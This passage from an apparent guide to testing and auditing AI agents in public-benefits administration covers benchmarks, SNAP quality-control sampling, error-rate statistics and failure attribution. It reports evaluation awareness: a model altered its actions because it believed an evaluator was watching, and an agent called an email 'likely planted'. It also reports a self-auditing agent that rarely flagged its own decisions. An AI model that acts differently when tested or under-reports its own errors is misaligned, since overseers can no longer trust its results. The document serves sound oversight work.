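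A language model did most of the classifying, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on a sample of papers. The model labelled the tasks in 27.3% of papers as forming a process, compared with 8.8% for the researchers. Because it overcounted these papers, the finding that no benchmark qualifies is more convincing. But it labelled fewer papers as relevant to the public sector than the researchers did (15.2% against 23.5%), so it could have missed a candidate. Since so few papers measure fairness, the conclusion probably holds for work published up to then.

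Some benchmarks published since the review come closer. *CXBench* (2026) turns regulations into 53 "rule cards", each with a legal source, an obligation, the evidence required and a way to check it, and builds 120 customer-service tasks from them. An agency could do the same with the duties listed in its scope. *SQBench* (2026) covers public administration, but it ran each task only once per configuration and did not compare the results with human experts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that single runs are a common weakness.

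*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out that evaluations rarely check whether an agent asks some users for more clarification than others, or applies rules to them less consistently. An agent could therefore pass most benchmarks while treating users unfairly, for example by asking one group of claimants for twice as many documents.

### Three tests set in public services

In *HoosierHelp*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could direct people to the right help. They built a database of 3,971 services in Indiana, such as food banks and housing support, and had a language model play people with particular needs. In 240 conversations, the agent had to find out what the person needed, search the database and recommend a service. The researchers separately scored the recommendation and whether the agent's search had included all the person's requirements.

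Qwen3.7-Max recommended the right services most often, in 67.5% of conversations. GPT-5.4 scored highest on searching with the right requirements, at only 38.75%. So agents often found a suitable service after losing track of something the person had said, such as which documents they had. In a real case, that detail might determine whether the person could use the service.

The agents did much worse when people contradicted themselves, for example by saying both that Thursday morning suited them and that it didn't. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 81% with straightforward users to 19% with contradictory ones. It fell less, from 72.5% to 56%, when no service matched a person's first preference and the agent had to ask what else would do.

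The other five models were Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. None of the seven is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores probably understate the performance an agency could get now. The test also limited conversations to eight turns and accepted only one answer per need, although several services may be suitable. But contradictory replies are common in casework, and a drop of that size is a good reason to include them in any test.

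In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) examined what agents do with vague instructions. They created four workplaces, including a hospital planning its ward staffing and a city dividing up a budget, each with records containing problems such as overdue reviews and missing data. Under open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want", ten models read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced something or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When the researchers asked for a short summary of the files, the agents produced something in 86% of runs but read the records in only half of them. However, the request was loose enough that a list of file names might have satisfied it.

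Most of the ten models were small or old: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.5-Air, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-2603, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-8B. The agents also could not ask a person questions, and in about a third of the open-ended runs they wrote that they needed an instruction. Their inactivity is therefore weak evidence about how current agents behave. In a later round, the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and told the agents to see what needed doing. The newer model worked on at least one of the planted problems in 87% of its runs, but in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records. Results from one model are limited evidence, but they suggest that as models become more capable, the main risk may shift from agents leaving work undone to agents doing it wrong.

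*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used real assessments of homeless people in St. Louis. Each model compared households two at a time and chose which should have priority, and the researchers combined its choices into a ranking. They did this twice with each model and compared the two rankings, where a correlation of 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The correlation was between 0.13 and 0.25 for Llama-3-8B and between 0.03 and 0.48 for DeepSeek 7B, depending on whether the households were single adults, families or young people.

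To keep the data confidential, the researchers used only these two models, which could run on their own computers. Both are small and long out of date, so the figures don't describe a current agent. Even at the time, larger models such as GPT-4 were more consistent on a simpler task, mostly repeating their answers when the researchers showed them each of ten pairs of households ten times.

The city's official vulnerability scores were themselves poor predictors of which families and young people received intensive housing help, sometimes hardly better than chance. This finding doesn't depend on the age of the models. Caseworkers use their own judgment, and much depends on which housing is free that week. An agent that disagreed with the scores or the caseworkers would not necessarily be wrong.

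### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues) cites a US state agency's claim that its system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". An agency can test such a claim before anyone's payment depends on it. Before testing, it should write down which failures would stop the launch, because after months of work a team will be tempted to explain away bad results.

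Some failures should not go into an average. Rabanser and colleagues leave violations of safety rules out of their overall reliability score, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does great harm in the remaining 1% would still get a good average. A benefits agency might decide to halt the launch if the agent opens even one debt without a prior letter in any run, and to resume only after finding and fixing the cause. For less serious mistakes, it could give the same cases to experienced staff and require the agent to do at least as well.

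The choice of criteria can change which model comes out ahead. Kozachek and Srivastava describe how their university chose an assistant for admissions advice. Apertus-8B produced the most output, but over half of its open-ended runs yielded only generic filler. The university counted files that contradicted the records as failures and filler as a drawback, and picked Mistral-Small-2603, which produced very little output. That made sense for an assistant that can wait for instructions. An agency that needed an agent to deal with overdue cases might have counted inactivity more heavily against a model.

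### Closed cases and their appeals

Closed cases contain the misspelt names, missing pages and odd family circumstances that test writers tend not to think of. Testers restore each file to the day the case began. They remove the decision and everything after it, and release each remaining document only when the agent reaches the point where officials received it. The agent has to apply the law in force at the time.

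Scoring an agent by how often it agrees with officials' past decisions can rank a worse agent above a better one. Suppose officials got 10% of the old cases wrong. An agent that matched all their decisions would score 100% but be wrong in 10% of cases. An agent that decided 98% of cases correctly would score only about 88% (0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1), assuming each decision is a simple yes or no and the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the officials'.

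Appeal outcomes are a better standard than officials' original decisions, and testers should include plenty of cases in which the original decision was overturned. But appeal rulings can be wrong too. Dutch courts upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. People who appeal also don't represent everyone affected. In Michigan, many of those wrongly accused of fraud missed the deadline to appeal. Reviewers who don't know who made which decision should therefore look at every case in which the agent and the officials differ. They should also check a random sample of the cases in which the two agree, because an agent trained on flawed decisions, such as those from Robodebt, would agree with officials in the cases that most needed a second look.

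Old files also contain answers only to the questions officials asked. If the agent asks an employer for payslips that nobody requested at the time, the file can't supply them. Testers can either score the request and stop there or obtain the payslips, but they should not mark the agent down for failing to finish. The model's training data may also include published tribunal decisions, so the test needs unpublished cases as well.

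### Constructed cases, missing evidence and other languages

Testers can write cases for situations that are rare in old files or that officials handled badly.

| Constructed case | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| An alert concerns Anna Novak, the register also lists Ana Novak, and the search by reference number fails | Search by number again, or refer the match to staff |
| Someone earned a full salary for half the year and nothing after claiming | Use the pay for each fortnight, not an average |
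| Income is one dollar above the limit in one version and one dollar below it in another | Reach opposite results |
| A payslip and an employer's return give different wages for the same month | Ask about the difference before calculating |
| The law changed halfway through the period under review | Apply each version to its own dates |

Recognising that it can't decide yet may be the hardest thing for an agent. For *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), Afane, Ouyang and colleagues wrote unemployment cases based on training materials from Colorado's labour department, and left out of some cases a fact needed to decide them under the law. For example, someone who quit after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour might be entitled to benefits, but only if they had objected to the cut. Four leading AI systems, all given the relevant law and guidance, usually answered these incomplete cases with a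 firm yes or no, and handled only 15% of them correctly on average.

When the researchers used more elaborate prompts and told the systems to withhold a decision if information was missing, the systems also withheld decisions on clear cases. It worked better to make the systems list the facts the law required and identify any gaps before deciding, which raised accuracy to 89% across all the cases. These results date from April 2026, and newer models may need less help. Testers should still pair every incomplete file with a complete version of the same case. Otherwise, an agent that always asked for more documents would get a perfect score, even though it would make needless requests to claimants who had already sent everything.

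Testers should also measure the share of required checks that the agent carried out in time, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls coverage. Suppose 200 test cases require 1,000 checks, including one in each case for a claimant's reply before a debt notice. An agent that performs 950 of the checks in time has 95% coverage, but if the 50 it missed were all checks for a claimant's reply, it skipped that safeguard in a quarter of cases. Separate figures for each type of check would reveal this.

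To test how an agent handles replies in other languages, testers can take a case it handles correctly in English and replace the claimant's letter with one that gives the same facts in, say, Polish or Arabic. Rystrøm and colleagues point to MAPS, a benchmark that reports agents' performance in 11 languages, as a model for this. Machine translation would make the test too easy because it produces tidy sentences. Native speakers should write the letters as people really do, with abbreviations, local names for documents and dates such as 03/04, which could mean March or April. Testers should record extra questions and delays as well as wrong results. For each other personal characteristic, they need separate matched cases that differ only in that characteristic.

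Testers can't use constructed cases to estimate the agent's error rate on the real caseload, because they choose how many hard cases to include. A small set can also miss faults that affect only some cases. If a fault appears in 1% of cases of a certain kind, testers need about 300 cases of that kind for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A supplier who knows the test cases can adjust the agent to pass them, so the agency should keep some of them secret from the supplier.

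The agent may also notice that it is being tested. During the development of Bank-World, Gemini split one payment into two because it believed an evaluator wanted to see two deposits. In another run, an agent described an email as "likely planted". Rupawalla removed obvious clues and ran more tests. An agency can make its tests harder to spot by using realistic documents and leaving in the clutter of ordinary files.

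### Working in parallel without effect

In the last stage before launch, the agent receives the same new cases as staff and proposes an action for each, but only staff act. It should have no working access to payments, letters or the live register, because telling it not to use them might not work. Staff should not see its proposals, because they might follow them and make the agent look more accurate than it is. This stage should last long enough to include busy times, such as the start of a school year, and any change to benefit rates.

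Running the agent alongside officials, without acting on its output, shows how it copes with the cases now arriving, which may differ from those of three years ago. But the agent's letters aren't sent, so claimants can't reply to them. If the agent would have asked for a payslip and the official didn't, the agent's version of the case no longer matches the real one. Testers can fix this by giving the agent the official's updated file before each new step. The agent then always works from a file that people have kept in order, so testers need constructed cases to see how its own early mistakes affect the rest of a case.

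Parallel running also can't show how staff and claimants respond to the agent, including whether its letters would fill the phone queue. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for unemployment adjudicators in a sandbox and in a randomised trial, and concluded in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* that evaluation in context is essential. An agency could therefore start with a few hundred live cases and have an official approve each action that affects someone's money, while reviewers estimate the error rate from a random sample.

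A chatbot that advises caseworkers in Los Angeles went through similar stages. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, based on a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot, but that caseworkers tended to use it less over time. With an agent that acts, relying on it too much would be more dangerous, because officials who have approved hundreds of correct proposals may stop reading them. During the first weeks, the agency can add a few proposals with known mistakes to the approval queue, set up so that approving them has no effect, and count how many the officials catch.

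## Sampling live cases and estimating how many are wrong

Tests before launch can't show how many people get wrong decisions once the agent handles real claims, so the agency has to draw finished cases at random and investigate them again. American states were doing this in SNAP, the food assistance programme, long before AI agents existed. An auditor can adapt most of their method to an agent and learn from the ways some states got round it.

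### How SNAP reviewers re-investigate a case

States run SNAP, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees them. Each state draws two samples, according to *§ 275.10 Scope and purpose* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The active sample contains households that receive benefits, and the negative sample contains decisions to refuse, suspend or end benefits.

eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling* sets out how to choose the cases. States draw about a twelfth of each sample every month, usually by picking a random starting point in a list and then taking, say, every 500th household. A state with 60,000 or more active households must review at least 2,400 of them a year, or 1,020 if it promises not to use the smaller number as grounds for disputing the result. For negative cases the largest minimum is 800, or 680 with the same promise. Once a state has selected a household,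 it may not substitute another that is easier to reach.

The review of an active case goes well beyond checking the arithmetic. Under eCFR's *§ 275.12 Review of active cases*, it normally has these steps:

1. The reviewer reads the case file and notes the facts behind the benefit.
2. The reviewer interviews the household, usually face to face, and looks at its documents.
3. If the documents aren't good enough, the reviewer asks outside sources such as banks and employers. Where their answers contradict the household's, the reviewer normally contacts the household again before deciding which is right.
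4. The reviewer lists every fact that differs from what the state used, and records whether the agency or the household caused the difference.
5. The reviewer works out the correct benefit and compares it with the amount the state authorised.

A review like this would probably have caught the mistake in Ana Novak's case at the second step, because she would have said she had never worked for the employer.

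Together, states review about 50,000 active cases a year. *Improper Payments*, by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that federal staff then review about half of these again. A state that disagrees with a federal finding can take it to an arbitrator. According to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, the department uses regression on both sets of findings to calculate each state's error rate. In effect, it uses the cases that both have reviewed to correct the state's figure for all the others.

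### Payment errors and procedural errors

The payment error rate is a share of money. It adds overpayments and underpayments together, so $100 too much for one household and $100 too little for another make $200 of error. Small errors don't count, and the threshold, which was $37 a month in 2014, rises with the cost of a basic diet. By January 2026 an error of $58 was large enough to count, according to Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026).

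In June, USDA (2026) announced a national rate of 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, for the 2025 fiscal year. The year before, USDA (2025) reported a rate of 10.93%, which FOX6's *SNAP* splits into 9.26% overpaid and 1.67% underpaid. Rates vary widely by state, and GAO's list for 2023 shows 3.27% for South Dakota and 60.37% for Alaska.

These figures measure the share of benefit dollars counted as errors, not fraud or the number of households that received the wrong amount. Suppose ten households get $200 each. One turns out to be ineligible and another should have had $140. Two cases in ten are wrong, but the payment error rate is 13% ($260 of $2,000). The rate can also include money that reached the right people in the right amounts. In Georgia, if a household missed a single checkbox on its periodic report, the report was incomplete and the household's entire benefit counted as an error, according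 to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia had third highest SNAP payment error rate in country in 2024* (2025).

For negative cases, states calculate a separate case and procedural error rate. eCFR's *§ 275.13 Review of negative cases* tells reviewers to check whether the state's stated reason for the refusal was correct, and to report procedural problems even when the refusal itself was valid. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* gives the example of an unclear notice, which puts a case in error even if the household was ineligible. Because the process was wrong but the outcome was right, the remedy is a clearer notice rather than back payment.

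The division between agency and household errors can mislead too. Households historically caused about a third of errors, according to a 2005 figure that the USDA Office of Inspector General repeated in 2015. GAO reported that improper payments in 2023 arose mainly because states had not verified facts such as income and household size. But who gets the blame depends on how far back the reviewer looks. If a claimant does not answer a request for payslips, the missing income looks like the claimant's fault until someone notices that the agent wrote to an old address. Reviewers should blame the claimant only after confirming that the agent asked a clear question and that the claimant could have received it.

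Auditors should be careful about copying SNAP's exclusions. States may leave out differences that result from correctly applying wrong written policy from the federal agency, and many that arise in the first 120 days after a rule changes. These exclusions are reasonable for deciding whether to penalise a state. In an audit of an agent, however, they could remove a fault like Robodebt's, which came from following the manual, and hide mistakes in the months when new software is most likely to have them.

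### How some states made errors disappear

In 2015 the Office of Inspector General reported on quality control in eight states. All eight had used private consultants, review committees or both to reduce the errors that their own reviewers had found. Reviewers examined cases with an error more closely than the rest. In one case a reviewer collected additional payslips, which changed the household's average income and cut the error from $91 to $74. One state sent 53 error cases to a committee, which found ways to reduce or eliminate the errors in 16. The state's reported error rate then fell from 3.45% to 2.91%.

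Repeating a review only when the first answer is unwelcome creates bias, even though each review might look diligent, because some cases that looked correct would also have turned out differently on a second look. In seven of the states, the reported rate fell by an average of 55% between the year before they hired a consultant and the year after.

The federal food assistance agency objected that the inspectors had examined fewer than 2% of the cases and had not documented other possible reasons for the fall. The inspectors replied that they had drawn the cases at random and had found no evidence that better training or software explained such sudden drops. Later evidence supported the inspectors. Virginia admitted, according to the Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, that a consultant had trained its reviewers to "use whatever means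 necessary" to find a decision correct, and to find a reason to drop the case from the sample if they couldn't. Staff who objected faced threats and bad performance reviews. Louisiana was the fifth state agency to settle such allegations, according to the Department of Justice's *Louisiana Department of Children and Family Services Agrees to Pay*. The food assistance agency concluded in USDA's *SNAP QC Update* that the process contained "unacceptable bias".

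States had a motive, because low error rates earned bonuses and high ones could bring penalties. The bonuses in these cases have ended, but states will soon have more money at stake. Those with error rates of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of benefits, in most cases from October 2027. Digital Government Hub points out that states face no penalty for wrongly refusing or ending a household's benefits. A state could therefore improve its error rate by turning away people whose cases look complicated.

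An agency whose reputation depends on an AI agent would be tempted to undercount the agent's errors, so the team that runs the agent shouldn't review its cases. Reviewers should follow the same steps whether or not they have already found an error, and record a reason for every case they drop. An outside body can then re-review some of the cases, including ones the first reviewers called correct.

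SNAP's active sample leaves out households under investigation for deliberate violations and some that are appealing a decision. The negative sample leaves out people who withdrew their applications and those whose benefit period ran out. If Michigan had used the same exclusions to audit MiDAS, it could have left out people whom the system was wrongly investigating for fraud.

### How many of the agent's cases to review

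In the seven-step example, the auditor first needs a list to sample from. A list of cases where the agent changed a payment would include Ana Novak but not Anna, whose award stayed the same because the agent put her wages on someone else's file. The auditor should therefore build the list from the original alerts and the claims register, and investigate everyone a sampled alert might concern.

The number of cases to review depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a simple random sample, the usual formula is

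n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

where n is the number of cases, p is the error rate the auditor expects, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value that corresponds to 95% confidence. To estimate a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, the auditor needs 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825 cases. If the auditor repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the estimates would fall within a point of the true rate. Halving the margin to half a point takes four times as many cases, about 7,300.

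The size of the caseload hardly affects how many cases the auditor needs to sample unless the caseload is small, which is why SNAP sets the same minimum sample for every state with at least 60,000 active households. The formula relies on the auditor choosing cases at random, not on the agent's mistakes being independent, so it works even if one fault caused all the errors. It also assumes that reviewers find every mistake. If they miss a fifth of them, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be about a fifth too low.

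An agency that spread the 1,825 reviews over a year, at about 152 a month, would get a good estimate of the annual error rate but notice new problems slowly. If a fault began in October and affected 500 of that month's 100,000 cases, October's reviews would have a 47% chance (0.995 to the power of 152) of including none of them.

Reviewers also have to finish the sample. Suppose they complete only 1,200 of the 1,825 reviews and find 60 errors, a rate of 5%. If the other 625 cases were harder to investigate and 15% of them were wrong, the true rate in the sample would be about 8.4%. USDA requires a corrective action plan from any state that reviews less than 98% of its required sample. An agency should publish its completion rate next to its error rate.

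### Small groups and risky cases

A sample large enough for the whole caseload can contain almost nobody from a small group. A group that makes up 0.1% of the example caseload has 100 cases a month. A random sample of 1,825 would include fewer than two of them on average, with a 16% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,825) of including none. Even if the sample included one and it was correct, the auditor would learn very little about the other 99.

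Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the caseload into separate groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. The auditor can then review more cases where errors would be serious or where a group is small. Here is one way to divide the 1,825 reviews, with invented results:

| Stratum | Cases in the month | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
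| Claimants with a legal guardian | 100 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 |
| Other cases in which the agent cut a payment or opened a debt | 9,900 | 725 | 87 (12%) | 1,188 |
| Other claims closed for lack of a reply | 5,000 | 400 | 40 (10%) | 500 |
| All remaining cases | 85,000 | 600 | 18 (3%) | 2,550 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,825 | 165 | 4,258 |

The sample has a much larger share of risky cases than the full caseload, so the auditor has to weight each reviewed case by the number of cases in its stratum divided by the number reviewed. The weight is 1 for a guardian's case and about 142 for a case in the bottom stratum. Adding up the weighted errors gives an estimate of 4,258 wrong cases, or 4.3%. Without the weights, 165 errors in 1,825 reviews would give 9.0%, more than double that estimate.

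This design widens the margin of error for the whole caseload to about 1.2 points, compared with 0.9 for a simple random sample of the same size, but it narrows the margin for cut payments and debts from nearly 5 points to about 2.4. SNAP's rules allow such designs only if the overall estimate is at least as precise as one from a simple random sample. To meet that condition here, the auditor would have to review about 440 more cases from the bottom stratum. Comparing the error rates of two groups usually takes even larger samples.

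In risk-based sampling, the auditor gives cases a higher chance of selection if they are more likely to contain an error. The auditor can then reweight the results to estimate the overall error rate, but only if every case has a known chance of selection above zero. If reviewers check only the 1,825 most suspicious of 100,000 cases, they may find many errors, but they can't estimate how many are in the other 98,175.

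Intuition is a poor guide to which cases are risky. Digital Government Hub analysed SNAP reviews from 2017 to 2023 and found that self-employed people often had small errors but had fewer errors above the threshold than people with ordinary jobs. Households close to the maximum benefit had more errors above the threshold. The public data include only households that remained eligible, so they exclude people who should have received no benefit. The analysts also wanted to confirm the self-employment finding with fuller state data.

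They also recommend checking a selection rule for bias before using it. A SNAP review involves an interview and calls to employers, so a biased rule burdens the people it selects too often, even if their benefits are correct. The Dutch risk model that used nationality is an example of a selection rule that went badly wrong.

### Searching for common faults

An overall error rate can stay almost level while a new fault harms hundreds of people. Suppose the agent usually gets 4.5% of cases wrong, but an updated calculator handles 2,000 of the month's cases and gets 30% of them wrong. The overall rate rises to 5.0%, which is within the one-point margin of error. But if the auditor sorts the 1,825 reviewed cases by calculator version, about 36 will have used the new one, and about 11 of those will be wrong, compared with one or two at the usual rate.

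The auditor should group reviewed cases by everything they might share: the version of the model and its instructions, the rule applied, the data source, and the letter template. Some faults appear only when particular factors combine, such as one employer's payroll format and one version of the calculator.

Sorting the same cases in many ways produces false alarms. If an auditor examines 200 groups and investigates any result that would happen by chance one time in 100, about two groups will look suspicious even if nothing is wrong. A fresh random sample from each suspicious group will usually show whether there is a real fault. Once the auditor has confirmed a fault, they can use the logs to find the other cases that went through the faulty step, which the agency may have to reopen.

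Some checks can be run on every case instead of a sample. GAO describes a Maryland audit that found the state had accidentally disabled an important control in its SNAP system, leading to overpayments. Of 465,038 households that received benefits, 86,479 had incomes above the federal limit. Some of them may have been exempt, but the agency couldn't tell which. An agency can run this kind of check every night, and a sudden jump in flagged cases after a software update would be a strong warning. The check catches only problems that somebody has thought of and can define using recorded data.

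Appeals are another source of leads, but they distort how common each fault appears. Suppose one fault creates false debts for 500 people and 20% of them appeal, while another underpays 2,000 people by a few dollars and 1% of them appeal. The agency receives 100 appeals about the first fault and 20 about the second, although the second affects four times as many people. People who were overpaid have little reason to appeal.

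Ignoring appeals would be just as wrong, because a single successful one can reveal a fault that a random sample missed, as happened when Australian tribunal members found fault with income averaging. For each successful appeal, the auditor should look up which model version, rule and data source the case used, then sample other cases that used the same ones. The auditor should leave these extra cases out of the estimate of the overall error rate, because they weren't chosen at random.

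### What AI reviewers add

Human reviewers can investigate a few thousand cases a year. A second AI system could read the records of all 100,000 cases every month, compare each letter with the file, and flag any that look wrong. The agency would then need to know how far to trust the flags.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a related task. The researchers built an AI auditor that looks for faults in the tests used to measure AI, and compared its findings with faults that people had confirmed in three sets of tests. Using Claude Opus 4.6, the auditor found 63% to 83% of the known faults (recall), and 41% to 58% of its findings matched a known fault (precision).

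The precision figures are probably too low, since the lists of known faults were incomplete. In one set, people checked seven more tasks that the auditor had flagged and confirmed 8 of its 11 findings. Newer models may also do better. But faults in test tasks differ from faults in benefit cases, so an agency would have to measure its own AI reviewer's accuracy.

It can do this and estimate the error rate at the same time. Suppose the AI reviewer flags 8,000 of the 100,000 cases. Human reviewers investigate a random 500 of these and find 250 wrong, which suggests about 4,000 errors among the flagged cases. They also investigate a random 1,325 of the 92,000 unflagged cases and find 15 wrong, which suggests about 1,040 more. The total is about 5,040, or 5.0%. Treating every flagged case as wrong would have given 8%, and counting only the estimated errors among flagged cases would have given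 4%.

The margin of error for this estimate is about 0.6 percentage points, based on 1,825 cases reviewed by people. Simple random sampling would have required about 4,600 cases for the same precision. People can review fewer cases because the AI reviewer gathers most of the errors into a small stratum, even though half of its flags are false alarms. If the supplier updates the reviewing model or a new type of claim arrives, the share of errors among the unflagged cases may change and the correction may no longer be accurate, so people have to keep checking both flagged and unflagged cases.

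The 15 errors that the AI reviewer missed deserve the closest attention, because the agent and its reviewer may tend to miss the same things. If both use the same model, they may misread the same clause or produce the same plausible explanation. A model from another supplier might help with that, but it wouldn't help Ana Novak if it had only her file. The AI reviewer and the people who check it all need the original alert and the full register. If human reviewers also rely on the file, they will agree that the case is correct, and the calculation above won't correct the error.

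### When there are too many cases to review

An agency may also want AI reviewers to stop bad decisions before they take effect. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, Arslan (2026) simulated what happens when such reviewers are overloaded. AI agents decided which disaster victims should get scarce hospital beds. The patients came in pairs that had identical medical needs but differed in one personal characteristic, such as nationality or religion. A different outcome within a pair counted as bias.

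In one version, a single agent assessed the patients, allocated the beds and audited its own decisions. In the other, nine agents divided these jobs, and two of the agents only audited. Across 2,304 pairs, bias was about equally common in both versions, at 6.9% and 6.1%. The single agent flagged well under 1% of its own decisions for breaking any of five rules, while the separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the rule. A higher rate of flags doesn't prove that the flags were right, but an agent that almost never flags its own decisions can't serve as a safeguard.

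Arslan then limited the auditors to one review per round. Coverage, the share of cases they reviewed, fell from 100% to 65.6%. Judgment, the share of biased outcomes they caught among the cases they reviewed, was 81.6% without the limit and 85.7% with it, which is not a meaningful difference. When Arslan kept the limit but moved riskier decisions (refusals and decisions whose written reasons mentioned a protected characteristic) to the front of the queue, coverage rose to 91.7%. The auditors also caught 79.2% of all biased outcomes, up from 56.2%, but that gain could be due to chance.

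These percentages are based on small numbers. The nine-agent version produced only 70 biased pairs, and the 65.6% appears to be 21 out of 32. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is an old and weak model by late 2026, and nobody has repeated the experiment with other models. The finding about judgment is also partly a result of the design. The limit reduced the number of reviews but not the effort put into each, so there was little reason for their quality to fall. Human reviewers under pressure may instead read faster and miss more.

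The result about coverage is easier to apply, because any queue that grows faster than reviewers can clear it will leave cases unread. If an agency lets a debt go ahead because nobody reviewed it in time, it should count that as a missed review. It could also hold the debt until someone is free to review it. Sorting the queue by risk is a sensible way to prevent harm, but to estimate its error rate, the agency should draw a separate random sample or reweight the results.

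### Adding probe cases where the logs have gaps

Even a well-designed sample contains only situations that have already come up. When an agency plans to replace its agent with a new version, the old logs may include few examples of what the new version will do. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) proposes filling these gaps with probes, extra trial runs that the auditor aims at the missing situations.

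Their method begins by measuring how badly the existing data match the new agent's expected behaviour:

Ψ = sum of d² ÷ q

Here d is the share of the new agent's steps in which it will be in a given situation and take a given action, and q is the share of the data that shows the same combination. The sum covers every combination. Ψ equals 1 when d and q always match, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero for something the agent will do.

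Suppose the new agent will phone employers in 10% of its steps, but only 10 of the 1,000 steps in the logs are phone calls. If we treat all other steps as one combination, Ψ is 0.9² ÷ 0.99 + 0.1² ÷ 0.01, or about 1.82. If the auditor adds 100 probes that all involve phone calls, the data will contain 110 calls in 1,100 steps, which is exactly 10%, so Ψ falls to 1. The researchers prove that a limit on the estimate's average squared error is proportional to Ψ divided by the number of runs. If we count each step as a run for simplicity, the 100 probes halve that limit, while 100 more steps like the old ones would lower it by only 9%.

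A probe also has to reach the situation it tests by a route the agent could have taken. An auditor who wants to know how the agent handles two contradictory payslips can't start it at the calculation with both in the file, because the agent might have asked about the first payslip and never received the second. The researchers build this restriction into their calculation and update the choice of probes as results come in.

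The method gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives in two simulated environments and in a study based on real driving records from Waymo, the self-driving car company. It would be harder to apply to casework, because the auditor must know how likely the new agent is to take each action in each situation and must score the results as a single number. Few agencies could supply those probabilities for an agent built on a language model, and a single number would combine errors as different as a late letter and a false debt.

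The auditor can also use a simpler version. While the new agent runs alongside staff without acting, the auditor can list the kinds of step it takes and check how often each appears in the cases that people have already reviewed. If a kind of step is common in the new agent's work but rare in the reviewed cases, testers write complete cases that lead to it and run them in a copy of the system, where no real payment can change. Any estimate that includes these results should weight each kind of case by how often it occurs in the real caseload.

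## Finding the step that caused a wrong outcome

When reviewers reinvestigate Ana Novak's case, they learn that her debt is false, but not where the case went wrong. Until the agency knows that, it can't repair the agent or work out who else has the same problem. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the step and the component that caused a wrong outcome.

### The earliest correction that would have worked

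Most research uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Take a failed trajectory τ and correct one step, t. The earlier steps stay as they were, and the later ones follow from the correction. Write Z = 1 if the case ends in failure and Z = 0 if it ends correctly. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction turns failure into success:

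t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Here τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the trajectory with step t corrected. In Ana's case, the test gives these answers:

| Step | What the agent did | Would correcting this step alone have prevented the false debt? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read an alert | Read it correctly | There was nothing to correct |
| 2. Match it to a person | Picked Ana instead of Anna | Yes |
| 3. Obtain income evidence | Put Anna's genuine wages on Ana's file | Yes, if it had compared the name on the wage record with the claimant's |
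| 4. Request missing documents | Sent no letter | Only if Ana had received a letter, replied and persuaded the agency |
| 5. Apply the rules | Calculated correctly from the wrong wages | There was nothing to correct |
| 6. Send the notice | Told Ana the result | No, though a clearer notice might have helped her appeal |
| 7. Change the payment or start debt recovery | Opened the debt calculated at step 5 | There was no separate error to correct |

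Step 2 is the decisive step because, by convention, when correcting any of several steps would have worked, the earliest is chosen. This doesn't make the later mistakes less serious. If the agency fixed only the matching, it would still open debts without first asking people about them, which is a process error even when the debt is right.

The agency also needs to know which component failed, because each would need a different repair. In Ana's record, the agent's first search, by reference number, timed out. The fault could be in the register's search function, in instructions that let the agent search by name instead, or in the model, which could have tried the number again.

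### Asking an AI judge

The simplest automated method is to show the record to another language model and ask where the case went wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried this in three ways. In the first, the model reads the whole record at once and names a step. In the second, step-by-step judging, it reads one more step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds. In the third, binary search, it decides which half of the record contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

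A judge that reads Ana's whole record may pick step 7, where the harm becomes visible, instead of the earlier step that caused it. A judge that checks one step at a time can't be misled by later events, but it may flag a correct step before it reaches the mistake. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and the mistake is at step 20, it has only a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of reaching that step without a false alarm. Binary search takes about three questions for a seven-step case, but one wrong answer rules out the step that caused the harm.

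To compare these methods, the researchers built a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 records of failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Of these, 126 are short, with at most 10 steps, and 58 are longer, with up to 130. The table gives the results with GPT-4o as the judge, averaged over tests with and without the correct final answer.

| Method | Right agent | Right step, short records | Right step, long records |
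|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

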